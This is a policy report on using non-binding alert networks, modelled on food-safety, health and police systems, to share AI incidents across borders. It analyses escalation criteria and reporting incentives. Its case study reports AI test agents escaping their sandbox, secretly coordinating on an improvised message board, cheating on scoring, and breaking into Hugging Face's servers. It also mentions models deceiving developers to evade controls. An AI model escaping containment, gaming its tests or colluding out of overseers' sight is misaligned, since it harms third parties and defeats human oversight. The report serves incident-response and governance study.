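# Non-binding international alert systems as a model for sharing AI incidents across borders

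## What is a non-binding alert system, and why consider one for AI?

An international alert system is a network through which one country can warn others about a danger. If the system is non-binding, the countries that receive the warning have no legal duty to act on it. Police forces use such a system every day. When a suspect flees abroad, the country seeking them can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to send a notice to its other members. One member may arrest the suspect, and another may take no action without breaking any rule.

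Food safety, public health and cyber security bodies run similar networks. Governments and researchers are now asking whether AI needs one, so that a country that learns of a dangerous AI failure, a stolen model or a new kind of misuse can warn the rest. Governments could set up such a network faster than they could agree on a treaty, but it could not compel anyone to act on a warning. Its value therefore depends on how much a warning can achieve by itself, and the bodies that run the older networks have decades of experience with that.

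### The four steps of an alert

An alert is a message telling other countries or organisations about a danger they may need to act on. It takes four steps: someone detects an event, someone reports it, the network relays the report, and the recipients act.

Suppose a laboratory finds salmonella in chocolate that a factory has already shipped to thirty countries. The laboratory tells the national food authority. The authority's contact point, the office that sends and receives alerts for the country (ideally at any hour), reports the finding to the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN). The Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO's) *International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN)* (2023) describes a voluntary network of national authorities with a joint secretariat from two UN bodies, FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO). The secretariat, the central staff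 who check, translate and relay alerts, passes the details to the importing countries, and each of them decides whether to pull the chocolate from its shops.

An alert can fail at any step, and the remedy depends on which step fails. A poor country may have no laboratory to detect the problem, while a country with a good one may not report what it finds because it wants to protect its exports. The secretariat may hold the report over a weekend, or the importer may get it in time but have no inspectors to send. A law requiring governments to report might help when an exporter withholds information, but it wouldn't help a country that has no laboratory.

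Networks also need a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. If it is too strict, serious events go unreported, and if it is too loose, contact points get so many reports that they stop reading them.

### Voluntary, non-binding and unenforced

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, but they describe different arrangements.

INFOSAN is voluntary, so countries choose whether to join and, once they are members, whether to contribute. WHO says only that members are "encouraged" to report urgent food safety events and to answer requests for information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of teams that deal with computer break-ins, works in much the same way. A team that spots a new attack can choose whether to tell the others.

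A country uses an Interpol notice to ask other countries for something specific, such as an arrest or information on a person's whereabouts. The notice has no legal force of its own, and each recipient's national law determines what its police may do.

The International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries tell WHO about outbreaks that might spread, are binding, so a government that hides such an outbreak breaks international law. But the regulations carry no penalty, and WHO cannot fine the government or force its way in to investigate. The health system belongs in a comparison of non-binding networks because WHO cannot enforce the duty to report. It is also the best available test of whether a legal duty changes what governments do when nobody can punish them for ignoring it.

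A legal duty can attach to reporting, to acting on a report, or to both.

| System | Must a member report? | Must a recipient act? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFOSAN | No | No | None |
| FIRST | No | No | None |
| Interpol notices | No; a country asks for a notice when it wants help | No; each country follows its own law | None |
| International Health Regulations | Yes | No; WHO's recommendations during an emergency are advice | None |

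### Why AI raises the question

Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models, but people in nearly every country use them. When a model causes harm in one country, the cause is therefore often visible only in another.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impacts, scale or causal chains extend beyond a single state. In one of the paper's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a freely available model from the US company Meta. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local regulator can pursue the local company, but the foreign developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. Tran is concerned with who pays compensation afterwards, but the division between countries also matters for warnings. The regulator can see that patients were misled, while the people best placed to explain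 the fault work on another continent. Companies in many other countries may also have built on the same model without knowing about the fault.

In February 2026 a teenager shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, most of them at a school. OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, says its systems had flagged the attacker's account months earlier. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police, and OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. Caio Machado, a researcher at Harvard and The Future Society, an international civil society organisation for AI governance, also sees a cross-border gap in this case. Machado notes in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that after the shooting OpenAI asked provincial officials for help in contacting Canada's federal police.

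A ready contact point would have solved the last problem but not the earlier one, because a network of governments can share only what at least one government knows, and in this case only a company knew. Food authorities have their own inspectors and laboratories, but many AI incidents are first detected inside private firms.

Sometimes users have the information instead. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this point at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that knowledge about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, even though the businesses and governments that use the models also encounter serious failures. He proposed a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident,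 decide what to record about each, and look for secure ways to exchange reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

Wong's pilot would cover near misses as well as harm, as aviation reporting does. For an alert network, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Two kinds of incident, model theft and loss of control, come up repeatedly in the debate. Model theft means taking a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever copies them run the model, or copying its abilities by training another model on its answers (illicit distillation). Loss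 of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop it.

The world now learns of AI incidents largely by chance and voluntary disclosure. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that the public learned of these incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already require companies to report incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. Officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. A legal reporting threshold can therefore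 exclude a break-in at a major technology company, and a voluntary network that used the same threshold would exclude it too.

### The case for cross-border infrastructure

The Future Society made the fullest argument for building something new in a May 2026 report. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a short notice of the report, which Machado co-wrote, gives the report's premise that general-purpose AI causes harm across borders and that current ways of sharing information about these risks and responding to them are inadequate. The Future Society argues that incidents are multiplying fast and coordination between governments is lagging behind. It therefore wants governments, international bodies and the leading AI companies to build shared infrastructure across countries for jointly detecting, preparing for and responding to incidents. According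 to its *International AI Governance*, this involves common reporting frameworks, secure ways to share information, early warning systems and coordinated response.

This calls for much more than an alert network, which would carry warnings between its members but leave detection and response to them. In October 2026 The Future Society argued that, to keep moderate incidents from turning into crises, governments need both the ability to detect and respond at home and dedicated channels for sharing warnings with other countries. The channels probably cost less. A government with nobody to investigate AI incidents has few warnings to send and can do little with those it receives. Governments also need to settle what should count as serious. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), the record of closed expert discussions, treats agreeing on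 thresholds for unacceptable risk and building institutions to prevent and prepare for incidents as connected tasks.

It is hard to dispute that AI harm crosses borders, but the claim that better channels for sharing information would reduce it needs more support, because in some cases the harm is already widely known. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the US company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, some of them minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and India demanded compliance reports, but that no country could compel action outside its own borders. xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Major jurisdictions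 had reacted within days, so an alert would have added almost nothing, and it would not have given them the power over the company that they lacked.

Just Security concludes from this that sharing must be compulsory. It calls for a rapid response network among national AI safety institutes, including China's, with binding commitments to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Separate agreements between governments would oblige each to respond as far as its domestic powers allow. Governments would then have a duty both to report and to act, which is more than the health regulations require. Just Security argues that such agreements could take effect within months because they need no new treaty body. That may be right, but it names no penalty for a government that fails to report, so the duty might go unenforced, as the duty to report outbreaks has.

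Wong's pilot rests on the opposite bet, that countries will join sooner if they risk little by joining, then find out what works, and only then consider a wider framework. Companies' promises show the weakness of that bet. OpenAI has revised its criteria since Tumbler Ridge and says it would now report the same activity to the police. In the interview with CIVICUS Lens, Machado objects that a company can change its threshold again, that no independent body can review its decisions, and that the promise does not apply to its competitors. A country in a voluntary network can likewise stop contributing whenever contributing becomes awkward, which may be when the others most need its information.

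### Five tests for an alert network

The record of the older networks can help settle this if we ask the same questions about each: how widely members use it, how fast it works, whether members trust it, whether they free-ride, and whether its alerts change what anyone does.

Uptake means both how many members join a network and how much they use it, and INFOSAN shows why both matter. Food Safety News' *Only a few members make up bulk of information in INFOSAN* (2019) reported that its membership grew from 100 countries in 2004 to 188 of a possible 194 in 2018. Yet between 2011 and 2017, 123 of the 194 were involved in three or fewer food safety events, and 36 of those in none. Use has risen since then. Food Safety Magazine's *INFOSAN Responded to Most-Ever Food Safety Incidents in 2020–2021, Doubled from 2018–2019* counted 375 events in 2020–2021, up from 162 in the previous two years. A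 higher count could reflect readier reporting, better laboratories or more contaminated food.

Speed is the time from first detection to first useful action, and an average can hide which step causes the delay. A secretariat that relays every alert within an hour is not much use if governments take three weeks to decide whether to send one. The speed needed depends on the danger. Contaminated chocolate stays on shelves for months, but someone who steals a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

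Senders and recipients have to trust each other. The sender needs to believe that recipients will not leak the report, punish the sender for it or exploit the weakness it describes. Recipients need to believe that the alert is true and that the sender has no political motive for it. Wong accommodates the sender's concerns by saying that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. This is sensible, but it also gives every member a respectable reason to withhold information.

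Free-riding means using other members' alerts while contributing few or none. Any warning network creates this temptation, because the member that sends a report suffers the lost trade or embarrassment while everyone else benefits. Free-riding is hard to distinguish from an inability to report. Food Safety News notes that the active members of INFOSAN may be the ones with enough resources to detect unsafe food and report it. A member that sends no alerts might be hiding something, or it might have no laboratory. The same uncertainty will apply to any country that hosts no major AI developer and reports no AI incidents.

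The most important thing to know about an alert is whether it changes what recipients do, but this is also the hardest to measure. The numbers of alerts sent and opened are poor measures of it. Measuring it directly would require comparing what a country did after an alert with what it would have done without one, which nobody can observe. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as a recall that starts hours after a notice, an arrest at a border the suspect had crossed freely before, or a software fix that companies install the day after a warning when they usually take a month.

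## Which AI incidents could another country act on?

A warning is useful only if its recipients can still act on it when it arrives. They usually can when the warning is about contaminated chocolate, but AI incidents vary much more. Sometimes a foreign government or company can prevent further damage within hours by cancelling stolen passwords or fixing a flaw in its software. In other cases, the damage is complete before anyone outside the developer hears about the incident.

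The value of an alert depends on who notices the incident first, what others can do about it in the next few hours, and which of its effects nobody can reverse. These factors differ between AI agents acting out of control, stolen models, and misuse by criminals or states.

### AI agents acting out of control

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

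*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had improvised a message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally included impossible tasks in the test, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

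Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. The account of who noticed what, and when, comes mostly from the two companies.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had built a new board and found new ways onto the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online, and the next day agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. According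 to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated.

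The two companies made the connection when they compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI computer during its investigation.

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know that they were attacking anyone. If Hugging Face had sent AI developers an alert listing the computer names and accounts it had found, OpenAI might have recognised its own sooner. That might have protected OpenAI, whose agents kept working on its internal network and gained administrator access to part of it on 19 July. It would have been too late to save Hugging Face's data, because the attack on Hugging Face's servers was over by 13 July.

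Other companies could also act on the incident. OpenAI (2026) reported, in updates to its first public statement, that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. The company that runs such a service can close an account in minutes, whatever country the company is in. The agents had also exploited a flaw, unknown to JFrog, in the company's Artifactory program for distributing software packages. JFrog fixed the flaw after OpenAI reported it, and any other organisation that ran the program then had good reason to install the fix quickly. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys.

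None of this would have stopped the agents. OpenAI could stop them because they ran on its own systems, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. A foreign government could only have asked OpenAI to stop them. If the agents had been running on rented computers abroad, the company that owned the computers could have switched them off, and alerting that company would have been far more useful.

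Some of the damage was permanent. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data onto public pages. Replacing a password stops an intruder from using it again but does not bring back what the intruder has already copied.

An alert would have been most useful in late May, when OpenAI staff had seen agents get out of a sealed test and no outside company had yet been harmed. Other developers could then have checked whether their own tests were really sealed. They had reason to, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. But OpenAI probably would not have sent one, because the people in charge of its response had not understood what the team had seen. Running a monitoring system that OpenAI already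 used elsewhere on these tests would have done more than any international network. OpenAI now says the system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Recipients also need the means to act. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried models from Anthropic, but their safeguards treated much of the work as hacking and blocked it. It then switched to a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. A government office that receives an alert about an attack of this kind will need to have a suitable model ready beforehand to analyse the evidence before the attack ends.

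### Stolen model weights

Weight theft gives recipients much less time. The developer, or the cloud company that stores its models, is likely to notice first, if anyone does. After that, the developer may learn nothing more, because the thief can run the model on other computers without contacting it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado give this as a reason to raise the alarm at once. They argue that if a developer waits until it knows of harm, the harm may already be severe and irreversible, and it may be too late to intervene.

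No public account of a weight theft is as detailed as those of the Hugging Face break-in, so we can only reason about what recipients of an alert could achieve. That depends largely on where the stolen files are. A large model takes up a lot of storage, so a thief may well put it on a rented server first. If the developer can identify that server, the hosting company could freeze the account and the local police could seize the machine. These steps fall to people in the country where the server is, and an alert that reaches them within an hour or two might let them recover the only stolen copy.

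Once there are several copies of the stolen weights, nobody can be sure of finding them all. If the thief publishes the weights, websites can slow their spread by taking them down, but everyone who has already downloaded them keeps a working model. The developer cannot update that model, switch it off, or stop its new owners from training away its safeguards. An alert could not undo the theft, but it could help recipients prepare for the consequences. Other developers could look for the same intruder in their own systems, and governments could warn hospitals and banks about what the stolen model can do.

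Developers can do more before a model's weights are stolen than anyone can do afterward. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it was able to move the weights to restricted storage and remove the copies its researchers had been using because it knew where those copies were.

### Copying a model through its answers

Illicit distillation is slower, so it is better suited to alerts. The copier needs the model's answers to a very large number of questions, so the copying may take weeks, and it leaves traces in the developer's records throughout.

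In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check them because Anthropic holds the records.

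The developer whose model is being copied is almost always the first to notice distillation, but it sees only the questions sent to its own models. A copier who loses access to one company's models can move to another's. Other developers could search their records for the same accounts, payment details or patterns of questions, and companies that resell access could close the accounts they supply. Anthropic said it had shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which amounts to an informal alert.

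An alert halfway through a distillation campaign would protect the answers the copier had not yet collected. It could not recover those already collected or any model trained on them, particularly if the model's makers have published its weights. Governments have a smaller role than companies. Distillation breaks a developer's terms of use, but it is much less clear which laws it breaks. The government best placed to stop a company may also be glad that the company is catching up with foreign rivals.

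For these reasons, a single alert category for "model theft" would serve recipients badly. An alert about stolen weights has to reach a hosting company within hours because it may be useless a day later. An alert about distillation can take a few days to prepare and should go mainly to other developers, with enough technical detail for them to search their records.

### Misuse by criminals and states

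When someone misuses a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can see the requests and may recognise an attack before the victims do. It can also close the attacker's account without asking any government. If the attacker runs a freely available model on private machines, no company sees the requests, and the victim is the first to find out. During the July break-in, Hugging Face could not tell which kind of model the attacker was using.

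Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using its service. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a state-sponsored group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic said the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Over about ten days, Anthropic established the extent of the campaign, closed accounts, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November.

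Foreign recipients could do a lot in this case. A government that learned which organisations on its territory were targets could help them look for intruders, disconnect affected machines and replace passwords. Other AI companies could check whether the same group was using their models, or had moved to them after Anthropic closed its accounts. Cyber security teams do this work routinely and can start within hours if the alert specifies what to look for. An organisation that Anthropic had not identified as a target probably learned of the campaign only when it became public, about two months after its discovery.

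Once a spy has stolen documents, no country can take back the information. Warning every country about a campaign that one of them sponsored is also awkward, because the sponsor would learn how much the defenders know. This is less of a problem with ordinary criminals, because most governments want to catch them and can make arrests at home that the victim's country cannot.

### A procedure for deciding what to escalate

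A contact point cannot reason through each incident from scratch at three in the morning. It needs a procedure, and Gomez and colleagues have written one and tried it on real events. They present the work under two titles. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out the criteria in full and compares them with existing laws, while *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* concentrates on the test. The team started with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of older fields such as public health and finance. It reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

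1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude incidents of this type, as they often do for military uses? Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Has a model helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone taken a model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a model? If so, the incident goes straight to the highest response, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
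4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread across borders.** Do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. **Irreversible harm across borders.** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
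8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, either because the incident meets the third criterion or because it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. "Alert" means other countries should receive information or help, typically because of a near miss or a cross-border problem that is not yet severe. "Discard" means no international response is needed. In practice, both "escalate" and "alert" would begin with a message to other countries, so an alert network would carry both kinds of message.

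The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the result depends on who assesses the incident. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could have stopped at the third criterion, because it had lost control of its agents. Hugging Face could not have known that on 16 July. It knew that AI had caused the incident, but the attack looked much like one launched by a criminal. It would have had to continue down the list, and might have reached "alert" for an incident that OpenAI would have escalated. Gomez and colleagues left the attacker's intentions out of their criteria because people can rarely establish them early on. "Loss of developer control" is similarly hard for anyone except the developer to establish.

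### The test on ten incidents

The team applied the criteria to ten incidents to determine whether each would have been escalated, at which step, and on what evidence. It then varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. The result was "escalate" for five incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three. The right-hand column shows who had the evidence.

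| Incident | Outcome | Who had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | The developer |
| Mass production of sexualised images with Grok | Escalate | Users and outside researchers, as well as the developer |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Developers, from their usage data |
| Russian influence campaigns using AI-made news | Escalate | Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors |
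| Russian-linked websites seeding AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Security researchers |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | The maintainer |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Indian authorities |
| Military use of AI to select targets | Discard | Journalists |
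| School shooting by a user whom OpenAI had flagged | Discard | The developer |

The criteria worked best for single, severe events with an identifiable AI cause. The espionage campaign went straight to escalation, although it does not fit neatly under any of the three conditions in the third criterion. The criteria ruled out the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the military case because of existing exclusions, and the Tumbler Ridge school shooting because AI had not caused it. OpenAI's systems had only been in a position to detect the danger of the shooting. A network using these criteria would therefore not have carried a warning about the attacker, and a country that wanted such warnings would have to arrange them separately, perhaps through the police.

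The team escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm only after grouping many small incidents together, and both decisions are still open to doubt. The team reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, because these have no good measure of distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no rule for adding those scores up. Two of the five escalations therefore rest on the assessors' view that the combined harm was obviously severe. The team chose and assessed the incidents itself, and it accepts that other assessors might have decided differently.

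The outcomes also do not match what recipients could do. Regulators in several countries were already acting on Grok, so nobody needed an alert about it. At Moltbook, researchers took under three minutes to get into a database holding about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the digital keys that programs use to log in. Owners who are warned in time can cancel such keys before anyone misuses them. Moltbook got the milder outcome because little harm had occurred, but it was the incident where a few hours' warning could have prevented the most harm. The criteria rank incidents by severity, and an alert network would also need to rank them by how much time is left to act.

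### Why existing triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied what they had learned to the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, as both stood in April 2026. They found four weaknesses. The most serious for an alert network is that both laws generally require reports only after harm has occurred.

Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. According to the team, the only trigger in either law that doesn't require confirmed harm is one in SB 53 for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A company could therefore know that its weights had been stolen and have no duty under these triggers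 to report the theft until it led to harm. By then the weights would have been copied, so a hosting company could no longer retrieve the only copy.

Early triggers can produce false alarms, so Gomez and colleagues keep the list short. They would escalate before harm occurs only if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage it leads to. The International Health Regulations already work this way, requiring governments to report any case of smallpox to WHO without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Theft of model weights meets all three conditions, provided that the stolen model is dangerous enough. Distillation may not, because it takes longer and usually yields an imperfect copy.

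The second weakness is that the laws treat each incident separately. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but millions of them at level 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but gives no method for spotting a pattern. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance, by contrast, require banks to combine related failures that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply because related incidents may be spread across several developers and countries. A shared network could help, since each member might hold one report that means little without the others.

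Some thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. To decide whether an incident infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a company would first have to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. SB 53 sets clear numbers (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but they are so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below them. The finance rules also use numbers, but set lower limits on several measures, such as 100,000 affected customers, 24 hours of disruption or two affected EU countries.

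The last weakness concerns harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Treating this as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but the network would miss a large problem if it left it out. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks monitor fraud, where some loss is normal and staff raise the alarm when it rises above an agreed level. AI companies do not yet measure these harms in the same way, and each in effect decides for itself what is normal. To use the banks' method, they would first have to agree on definitions and then collect data continuously.

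Better triggers would not solve what the team calls detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, almost everyone who can see the danger before it does harm works for the developer, and these people have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues treat this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting would apply to stolen weights and to agents that escape from a test, but it would not help with the Russian influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

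## Why would a country or company report at its own cost?

Whoever sees an AI incident first often has good reasons to keep quiet. A developer that reports the theft of its model weights may face lawsuits and lose customers. A government that passes on the report may damage one of its most valuable companies. In a non-binding network, nobody can order either of them to report, so they will usually report only if they expect to be better off.

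A country or company may fail to report an incident because it is concealing it or because it is free-riding. A concealer hides the incident because the news would hurt it. A free-rider may have nothing embarrassing to hide but not want its engineers to spend a week writing up an attack they have already beaten. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. The threat of expulsion from a network probably won't persuade a company to report if it fears a ruinous lawsuit, and the threat of exposure gives a free-rider little reason to report if it has broken no promise.

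The worked examples below use simple arithmetic to show when each problem arises. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

### When silence pays

Suppose a company's AI agents have broken into a foreign hospital's computers, and only the company knows. If it reports this, it suffers a loss L from reduced trade, lawsuits and embarrassment. It also receives help worth A, such as other companies' records of the same agents. Its net loss from reporting is therefore L − A.

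If the company keeps quiet, the incident comes out anyway with probability q. The company then bears L plus a further penalty C for concealment, and gets no help. If the incident stays hidden, silence costs nothing. On average, silence costs q(L + C), so reporting is the cheaper choice when L − A is less than q(L + C). Dividing both sides by L + C gives:

q > (L − A) / (L + C)

With L = 100, A = 10 and C = 20, the company loses 90 if it reports and 120 if it gets caught. It should report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 90/120, or 0.75. The table shows how that threshold changes.

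| Change | L | A | C | Reporting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 |
| More help | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| News does less damage, however it comes out | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | 100 | 10 | 80 | 0.5 |
| News does less damage only if the company reports it | 50 if reported, 100 if discovered | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

Halving L encourages reporting less than one might expect, because it also reduces the loss for those who get caught. Halving it only for those who come forward works much better. Raising the penalty, C, also works, but C has to quadruple to have the same effect as 30 units of extra help. A network without enforcement powers can offer help but can't impose a heavier penalty.

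Aviation reduces the risk to those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points to a European Union regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reports with "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes. The regulation also requires the removal of identifying details. The paper adds that companies under-report when they fear exposing their intellectual property. Anonymity may not remove that fear if the technical details reveal which company reported.

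The risk of lawsuits is a harder obstacle to remove. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and withhold investigators' findings so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and recommends an anonymous, low-effort reporting channel. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it discloses a risk. An alert network could remove names from reports, but each country would have to create safe harbours in its own law and decide how far to protect a company from claims by people its product had harmed.

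### How likely is exposure?

Some AI incidents are much more likely to be exposed than others. When agents break into another company, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but outsiders may see nothing when someone copies a model's weights. The formula therefore predicts the most concealment for stolen weights, a case in which recipients also have only hours to act.

Outsiders sometimes find what developers have not disclosed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a dataset from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. The dataset moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and perhaps to November 2025. Such discoveries come too late for an alert, but a developer that expects researchers to examine the evidence for months afterwards should use a higher q.

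The same paper reports that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. A company may therefore fail to report an incident because it does not know about it, and in that case no change in L, A or C will make it report. This also makes it hard to penalize concealment fairly, because an investigator who finds an unreported incident may not be able to tell whether the company hid it or missed it.

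Share prices give a rough idea of the penalty for concealing an ordinary cyber attack. When outsiders discovered an attack that a company had withheld, its shares fell by about 3.6 per cent that month, compared with 0.7 per cent for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. On those figures, and leaving aside any help a company might get by disclosing, disclosure would lead to a smaller expected loss whenever the chance of exposure was above about one in five. But the gap probably exaggerates the penalty, because managers have more reason to withhold the worst attacks, which would have lowered share prices by more than 0.7 per cent even if disclosed. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) concludes that the evidence is consistent with under-reporting and suggests that regulators consider tighter disclosure rules.

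### What the outbreak model adds

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government deciding whether to report an outbreak when its evidence is private and imperfect. Reporting brings medical help but also prompts other countries to restrict trade. The government may avoid those restrictions by staying silent, but a widespread epidemic then becomes more likely.

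An earlier version, Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007), sets out the steps. The government decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks, then whether to report what it finds. WHO chooses how much help to give, and trading partners choose how much trade to cut off. In the basic model, the government reports if the trade restrictions cost it no more than it gains from the deaths that the help prevents at home. It ignores deaths abroad, so it reports less readily than would be best for the world as a whole.

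This model has no equivalent of C, because Malani and Laxminarayan assume that WHO has no power to punish a government and that nobody would impose sanctions on a country in the middle of an epidemic. Instead, a silent government comes under pressure when others suspect an outbreak. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries because of bird flu, and in 2006 French consumers cut back on poultry by 20 per cent before anyone had found the disease in France. A country that is already losing trade has less to lose by reporting an outbreak. The 2011 paper therefore finds that restrictions based on fear of an undetected outbreak encourage disclosure, although restrictions that follow a report discourage it.

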